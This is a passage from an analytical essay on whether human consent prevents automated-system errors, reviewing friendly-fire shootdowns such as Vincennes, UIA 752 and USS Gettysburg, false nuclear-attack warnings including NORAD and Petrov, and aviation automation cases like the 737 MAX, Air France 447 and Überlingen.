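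The system can also choose which four tracks the operator sees. The check saves most when p is close to the firing threshold. Compared with the better automatic choice, it saves 2.6 when p is 0.25 and 1.2 when p is 0.40. A queue sorted only by arrival time or threat level would waste some of the operator's attention on tracks the software could handle nearly as well.

Unfamiliar inputs are particularly likely to arrive in groups, because one cause can affect many tracks. Radar interference or a software fault might make a dozen friendly aircraft look like missiles within a minute, as may have happened when Echo Battery's screen showed 15 apparent missiles at once. An average of two deferred tracks an hour is therefore a poor guide to the load in the worst minute. An attacker can create such a load by sending decoys that are cheap to build and hard to classify.

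The operator's own error rate may rise under that load, much as the reliability of experts drifts in Mou and Wynn's work. If hurry and queueing increased the share of lost threats from 15 to 40 per cent, the expected loss from checking a track at p = 0.20 would rise from 4.9 to 6.4. The expected loss from holding is 6.0, so the system should then hold on such tracks without asking the operator.

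## Wrong shootdowns ordered by people

The calculations for deferral assumed that a person would stop half of the false engagements. In three well-documented cases, a person chose to fire on a harmless aircraft. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

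These three failures cannot show how often human consent works, because inquiries seldom examine crews that correctly hold fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July, and the warships in the Gulf shot down none of them. The failures are more useful for working out what people need besides the power to refuse. In all three, somebody had evidence that the target was harmless, but that evidence did not stop the person who fired.

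### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas on the Iranian coast for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the USS Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its tracks and its operators' button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare what the sensors had measured with what the crew had reported.

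The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was already fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was heeling in a sharp turn at 30 knots. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared the airfield. Commanders also remembered USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had attacked by mistake the year before. The rules of engagement were then revised to stress that a captain did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first.

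| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | 40 | One brief reply in a military IFF mode | Reported an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | No more replies in that mode | Told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching |
| 06:52 | 20 | A climb through 10,000 feet and no radar emissions | Held fire |
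| 06:53 | 15 | A continuing climb | Began reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 9 | A height above 13,000 feet, still climbing | Fired |

The F-14 label came from an operator, who queried the contact on a separate IFF console and saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The console accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The operator had set it to cover the Bandar Abbas area, and the setting did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day were also carrying radio signals unusually far. The reply may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

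The ship's main system received only a Mode 3 reply, with the code the control tower had given the airliner. Military aircraft can use Mode 3 too, so the reply did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. But the crew entered the contact as an F-14 and kept the label when the military reply never returned. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought, questioned the label.

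Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn it first. The description Less was given already contained the mistake. His operations office had airline schedules, but his staff had not plotted them in the room where he was directing the force. The schedule would have been of limited help, because flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

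The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings on distress frequencies. Its silence was again ambiguous, and obeying a warship could be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had a near miss with another airliner after turning as an American frigate directed.

### The reported descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who followed contacts on a console, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this over an internal voice circuit whenever he could because he feared that the gunboat battle was distracting his superiors, and towards the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown the altitude rising the whole time.

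General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought stress and fatigue were the most reasonable explanation. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way rejects data that do not fit. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's belief, but they may not have reached it independently. As with the Patriot batteries in 2003, their agreement may have added little evidence.

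The altitude error may also have come from a mix-up of track numbers, a possibility that *The Vicennes incident* examines. In Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asks about the contact using the track number 4474 and is told that 4474 is descending at 450 knots. That was true of the aircraft that held that number, but the airliner's number was by then 4131. If the mix-up was the cause, somebody read a correct display for the wrong aircraft, and a system that kept one number for each object would help more than stress training. The two explanations could both be true, since a crew expecting a diving fighter would be less likely to question an answer that described one.

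Rogers's main air defence adviser, who sat beside him, passed on the report without checking his own display, which would have shown that it was wrong. The adviser later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him. Rogers did not normally use his own altitude readout, and the large screens he watched could not show altitude as it changed. Rogers, whose consent the launch required, therefore never saw the altitude reading that contradicted what he was being told.

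Rogers had also moved his best air defence officer into the adviser's seat. That left the officer's usual post to someone inexperienced, who had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist thought this removed a second check on the reports.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the error had probably not settled the decision. He reasoned that the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, had ignored every warning and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

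Crist's view seems more convincing. Speed could not distinguish an airliner from an F-14, because Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and the Airbus was flying at about 380. A steady climb was one of the few signs that the aircraft was an airliner. Rogers had also shown that he would act on contrary evidence. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, his adviser wanted to fire, and Rogers refused because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. But the aircraft was much closer by the time he fired, so he might have fired even with the correct altitude.

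Rogers's refusal to fire at 20 miles gave him about two more minutes. A person in the loop is supposed to delay in this way, but here the delay made things worse because the only important new information to reach him was false. Crowe put Rogers's decision time at less than five minutes, counting from when Rogers learned of the threat, and Crist put it at less than one, counting from when the aircraft came within about ten miles. Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which left little time for an argument but enough to look at a display.

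None of this shows that Aegis would have held fire on an automatic setting. It measured the airliner's climb correctly but could not identify the type of aircraft, and the inquiry did not test what the system would have done on that setting.

The crew's version also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing, at 400 to 475 miles an hour and inside the corridor. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely largely on witnesses who sincerely remembered a dive.

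### What the captain of USS Sides concluded

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Her captain, David Carlson, also received no answer to his warnings. He ordered his crew to point a missile-control radar at the aircraft, since a fighter with a warning receiver would probably react, but it did not. His crew detected no emissions typical of an F-14, and his radar showed a gradual climb. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the contact "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

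The Vincennes crew had much the same evidence. They had also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft and detected no emissions from it. The two crews differed mainly in how they interpreted the evidence, perhaps because Carlson's crew was not fighting gunboats.

Carlson did not send his assessment to Vincennes because, according to Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own. It did, but the people using Aegis had misread or misreported the picture, and Carlson could not see that from another ship. Rank may also have discouraged him, since Rogers had tactical command of Sides, but the Command gives only the radar assumption as his reason.

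A human check needs a separate opinion like this one, which came from another crew using another radar and was right. But Carlson could not veto Rogers's missile launch, and apparently no procedure required him to report a disagreement. He could have reported in a few seconds that Sides showed the contact climbing. That might not have changed Rogers's mind, but it would have given his adviser a reason to look at the display in front of him.

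Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew. Crist gave the adviser a private letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that a senior air defence officer confirm any report received just before firing that changes the crew's understanding of the situation. Both changes would take little to implement and address the fault more directly than another layer of approval would.

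### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting a counterattack. The unit fired its short-range Tor system twice, about half a minute apart.

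Iran's accident investigators blamed the misidentification on a misaligned radar. The crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it properly, which left an error of 107 degrees. An object to the south-east, at a bearing of 143 degrees, would then appear at 250, roughly west-south-west. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main international airport could look like something approaching the capital.

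By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but his message did not get through. The procedures required approval from a higher level before he could fire. He received no answer and fired anyway. The requirement failed because he was able to launch without that approval. Air traffic controllers had cleared the flight for take-off, so people elsewhere in Tehran knew what was in the sky, but the link between them and the operator was not working.

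Accounts differ on how long the operator had to decide. A Revolutionary Guard commander said soon after the shootdown that it was ten seconds. The investigators' chronology puts more than ten seconds, but less than a minute, between the attempted message and the first launch. If the longer figure is right, the operator had some time to try the centre again.

Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, did not find this explanation sufficient. Its Transportation Safety Board complained that Iran's final report of March 2021 described what had happened without properly explaining why. That June, a separate Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned to destroy the airliner, and that it thought the operator had probably acted on his own. But the team held that Iran had not supported its explanation with enough evidence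 and had concentrated on a few junior people, while senior civil and military officials had kept the airspace open during a missile alert. The team could not examine the missile unit or interview the operator.

Geometry supports some of Canada's doubts. Rotating a radar picture changes every bearing and heading, but not height, speed or distance. The Revolutionary Guard said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. A cruise missile approaching its target usually flies low. This aircraft was climbing steadily, as was the airliner that Vincennes shot down, and the misalignment would not have hidden the climb. The misalignment can therefore explain why the object seemed to come from the wrong direction, but not why the operator discounted its height.

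### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT (22 December local time), it fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not speak up firmly when something looked wrong.

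TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the 152-page report to list several ways the ship's IFF had been failing, including old data left on the screen and missing Mode 5 replies. The Link 16 network, which carries friendly aircraft's reports of their own positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that the network went down for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the launches.

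The crew had also reduced the coverage of Gettysburg's main radar until shortly before the engagements because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar on the airborne early warning aircraft overhead was faulty. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets therefore appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser's screens, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The article also says that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the IFF fault.

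The cruise missile label was plausible. The Houthis, the Yemeni group fighting the strike group, had answered American air strikes sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quoted a US official as saying that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. A jet landing on a carrier also flies towards the ships that the cruiser is defending.

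The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new team had just taken over the watch and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The crew therefore gave the missing identification too much weight. Unlike the probable transponder fault on the Tornado, a fault in the ship's IFF can make every friendly aircraft appear not to reply, and a missing reply is then no evidence of a missile. With a warning on the screen that IFF was unreliable, the crew would have known to disregard it.

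The crew also had little recent experience with the group to fall back on. Gettysburg had operated with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a tanker shortage had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Her crew had not helped to plan that night's strikes, and the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return. Commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he raised his concern with his superiors. By the time the two jets approached, people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, which implied that anything still flying towards the group was hostile.

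### "Stop shooting at us"

The crew of the first jet watched the missile leave Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile heading for them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

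The Washington Times says this missile "deactivated" before impact, which might suggest that someone on the ship aborted it. The aircrew's account fits a simple miss better, because they felt their jet shake as the missile passed and saw it hit the water.

The strike group's lawyer was the first person in its command to see that something was wrong, noticing at 11.25 p.m. GMT that a supposed enemy missile now had a friendly track. Then somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the finding that the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Both accounts can be true, because a shout on a radio circuit is not an order, and people who believe they are under missile attack may not connect it with the track on their own screen.

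Both launches were between 11.25 and 11.26. That left about a minute to save the second jet, and an order given after five minutes was far too late. The investigation nevertheless found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second engagement, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that people across the group had the information and the time to prevent the incident.

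The Navy's counterpart to the Army's management by exception is "command by negation". Under it, a launch can require one person's consent on the ship, while everyone above that person can only override the decision. Rogers used it on Vincennes, where he left the air picture to his adviser and concentrated on the gunboats. On Gettysburg, the captain had to approve a launch, and the admiral's staff could stop it only by objecting in time.

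Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The published accounts do not give the reason. If somebody recognised the mistake and held back, that would be evidence for requiring human consent.

### Two captains, two verdicts

The investigators held Hodges mainly responsible. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain awareness, and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology.

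In 1988 Crowe and Crist excused Rogers, although his ship's systems also held data that should have raised doubts. They did so partly because they judged him by what his subordinates had told him. Investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available", which included faults that his watch team did not know about but that he could have discovered beforehand. This stricter standard gives a captain a reason to check the state of the equipment before a fight. It is less useful in the last minute, when a captain can do little except rely on the team. The redactions make it impossible to judge how clear the evidence of friendly aircraft was.

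It is unclear whether Hodges lost his job over the incident. Some outlets say the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses the same word, but "relieved" is also the ordinary naval term for one captain taking over from another. Hodges had also served about two years, which is a standard tour. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official says penalties ranged from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but declines to say who received them.

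The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice. This seems the more useful criticism, because each fault was visible to somebody before that night and assessing them together did not require a decision within a minute.

Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other surface ships, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The officials said the software work was continuing, and they gave no test results showing that crews with the repaired system misidentify fewer aircraft.

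The launch happened only because the IFF failed and the watch team did not know that more jets were due back. Requiring the captain's approval could not make up for either failure. Prosecuting or retraining the person who consented would not have repaired the IFF on any other ship, and repairing the IFF alone would still have left the watch team unaware of the returning jets.

### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

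Two incidents from 2026 are too poorly explained to serve as further tests. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences shot down the three F-15Es in March, but not how they came to mistake the jets for enemies or whether software played any part.

The loss of the American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December is no clearer. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Central Command's finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft is preliminary and that a full investigation is under way. The command said the loss followed several Iranian drone and missile threats in a "highly dynamic operating environment".

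"Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot misidentified the F-16, that a sensor did, or that a weapon meant for something else went to the wrong aircraft. Each would call for a different remedy, and Central Command has not said which happened.

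## Human checks in missile warning and aircraft automation

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg each approved a launch without seeing the evidence against it. American officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980 were better placed, because they could check the computer's warning against reports straight from the sensors.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then detected the missile itself, so a natural event was unlikely to set off both.

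Four command posts monitored the results: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland. All four received data on submarine-launched missiles directly from the satellites and one type of radar. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so officers there could compare it with the direct data.

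A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to reach North America, but one launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that a 1960s radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch off the North American coast.

Nobody on duty in these posts could order retaliation. Duty officers first discussed a detection in a "missile display conference". If the danger seemed possible, they held a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect the forces. Only a "missile attack conference" would include the president, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called one. Officers held 78 missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats in 1979, about one every five days, and 69 in the first half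 of 1980, which gave them far more practice at rejecting false alarms than a Patriot crew gets.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. The National Security Archive gives its size as 1,400 missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, which is unsurprising because people who write test scenarios try to make them look real.

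*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the false alarm for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts it at eight. In either case, a missile from Soviet territory would still have been in flight, but one from a nearby submarine might already have landed.

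No one raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. But ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Brown accepted that people had made mistakes in these launches and promised to review the procedures for both.

The US Space Force traces the false alarm to a test of new warning software that was supposed to run on an offline backup. How the data crossed to the live system is still unclear. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a similar error before the centre opened, in a March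 1980 radar test. The system treated a simulated target as real, and NORAD called a conference about a minute later.

### A circuit that wrote twos

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes a false warning on 3 June 1980. At 2.26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. At 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

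Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers disbelieved the screens: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and different command posts saw different attacks. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no missiles. In the Patriot battalion's case on 2 April 2003, by contrast, several units reported the same false missile. The 1980 fault was easier to catch because it was random. If it had put the same plausible number on every screen, the only one of the three reasons left would have been that the sensors had detected nothing.

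NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent circuit caused false warnings by replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers because they had no display of outgoing messages.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the false data within two or three minutes. Yet the conference took 32 minutes to end, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater noticed this confusion and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

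NORAD added a software check, but it did not catch the error when the twos returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD was running the same equipment that day to reproduce the fault.

American bomber crews deliberately started their engines even on doubtful warnings. Brown explained that the United States had once kept armed bombers in the air at all times but now kept them on the ground, so crews had to prepare for take-off at any sign of attack, however unlikely. Starting the engines took little effort and was easy to reverse, and crews still needed orders from senior leaders before they could attack. The danger was that Soviet officers might notice the preparations and respond. The National Security Archive reports that an American official, asked about such a chain reaction, could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as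 American ones.

After June, NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and installed a display of outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right if GAO meant steps such as launching bombers to protect them from attack. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, adds that officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The officers' good record therefore reflects how they performed in fairly calm conditions.

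### What Petrov could decide

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported first one American missile launch and eventually five. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union had added these satellites that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

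The satellite probably saw sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the sensor, but near the equinox the Sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into it. The sensor probably detected real light each time, but the software had no category for its source.

According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The lack of a radar signal must have been weak evidence at the time, because the radars would have detected a missile only about halfway through its flight, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided in under five minutes. He relied mainly on knowing what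 a real attack should look like. He was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did after reaching this verdict. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he decided not to report the launches. Peace Magazine says an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, which Forden and colleagues think is possible because his superiors seem to have been calling him for information. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a thinly sourced chronology, says the warning never went beyond the early-warning command. Petrov most likely told his superiors that the alarm was false.

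Petrov could declare the satellite warning valid or false. He could not launch anything or order a launch, and he could not stop the alert if it went up the chain of command automatically. At least three levels of command were above his: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could have decided to act.

The BBC also writes that Soviet protocol called for a retaliatory strike. Podvig (2025) argues in *False alarms and incidents* that such events should be judged in the context of nuclear doctrine and command, and that context weakens the claim. Soviet planners had organised their forces to survive an attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s they began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but even then they intended to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At most, a warning could have led the General Staff to issue a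 preliminary command to ready the forces. Petrov's report alone therefore probably did not prevent a war. His decision was still a good one, because he could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American bases from a very different angle. The Sun could not blind both at once, so Petrov's successors had the independent sensor he had lacked.

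### The Boeing 737 MAX

In all these warnings, the automated system could only inform people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software moved the controls, and the pilots had to stop it.

The software, called MCAS, was meant to lower the nose when the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped. It began again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

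On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots could have ended the problem by using two switches beside the throttles to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the evening before and flown on to Jakarta, possibly helped by a third pilot in the cockpit. According to the Indonesian accident report, the earlier crew did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know that this had worked.

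Boeing had left MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, out of the manuals, so the accident crew could not have learned about the system there. The company had assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser wrongly, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator without the other effects of a failed sensor. In the real aircraft, the same bad reading also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude. The override worked, but the pilots had to identify the real fault among several false warnings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

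Pilots knew about MCAS by the time of the second accident. On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew used the cutout switches to disconnect power to the stabiliser motor. By then the nose was too low, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have restored power so that the motor could help, but this also let MCAS act again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

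Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the crew bears. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The American board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the speed and following existing procedures. If the board is right, pilots could use the override only by also doing several other things correctly in the first minutes, which makes it a weak safeguard against a failure that one sensor could cause.

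The redesign, which US regulators approved in 2020, relies less on the pilots. The old software did not use the second sensor, whose readings contradicted the first's on both accident flights. The new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it can no longer command more than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the control column.

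### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the automation returned control to the pilots when its inputs became unreliable. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked all three sets of its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, at the same time. The autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet, and the flight control software switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling.

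The aircraft was still flying normally and would have continued to if the pilots had kept its attitude and engine power roughly constant until the ice cleared, and the speed readings returned in about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

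According to the French accident report, neither of the two co-pilots at the controls had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The captain was resting and returned after about a minute and a half. The cockpit displays showed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message indicated that the speed measurements had failed. The co-pilots received full authority within a second and had to work out the reason themselves.

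The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. It later became misleading when the measured speed fell so low that the software treated the measurements as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the warning, which had not been designed for an airliner in that condition.

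Abrupt handovers do not always end this way. The French investigators studied more than a dozen earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings at altitude, and all of those aircraft landed safely. Many of the crews had not followed the official procedure either. Most pilots can therefore cope with this kind of handover, but a system that relies on them to do so will sometimes fail because a crew cannot.

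### Taking control for a few seconds

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter does the reverse and takes control from the pilot. It continuously predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft comes within roughly a second and a half of the last point from which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

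In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive before he regained consciousness. No human check could have worked, because the only person who could reach the controls was unconscious.

Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, counted 10 pilots and nine aircraft saved by the system, according to Defence Blog. The count is probably several years old, so the current total is likely to be higher. It also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary pull-ups. But the basic claim is easy to believe, because a jet still diving that close to the ground would almost certainly have crashed.

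The designers put avoiding harm and not hindering the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so the system intervenes late. Pilots often fly low on purpose, and an earlier trigger would interrupt them and tempt them to switch the system off. The pilot can override the manoeuvre. If the system acts wrongly, the usual result is an unwanted climb lasting a few seconds.

In a more recent case, an automated system held control for longer. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure, and its Garmin Autoland system engaged by itself and landed the aircraft near Denver. AIN (2026) reports that this was the system's first activation in service. The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they chose to leave the system engaged. They could still have taken back control, and they had time to judge whether doing so would make them any safer.

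### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Switzerland noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later the aircraft's collision avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL aircraft to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the climb command, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The DHL crew followed the TCAS command and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the climb command, killing all 71 people on board.

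The controller was a separate but poor source of evidence that night. He was working alone at two screens and did not know what TCAS had ordered. Maintenance had disabled his radar's visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so German controllers who had seen the danger could not reach him. The two TCAS units had exchanged signals and chosen opposite manoeuvres, which would work only if neither crew manoeuvred against its unit's instruction.

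The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. The German accident report found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own manuals gave great weight to the controller. In January 2001, two airliners had also narrowly missed each other over Japan when one crew followed a controller against TCAS. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots should follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise.

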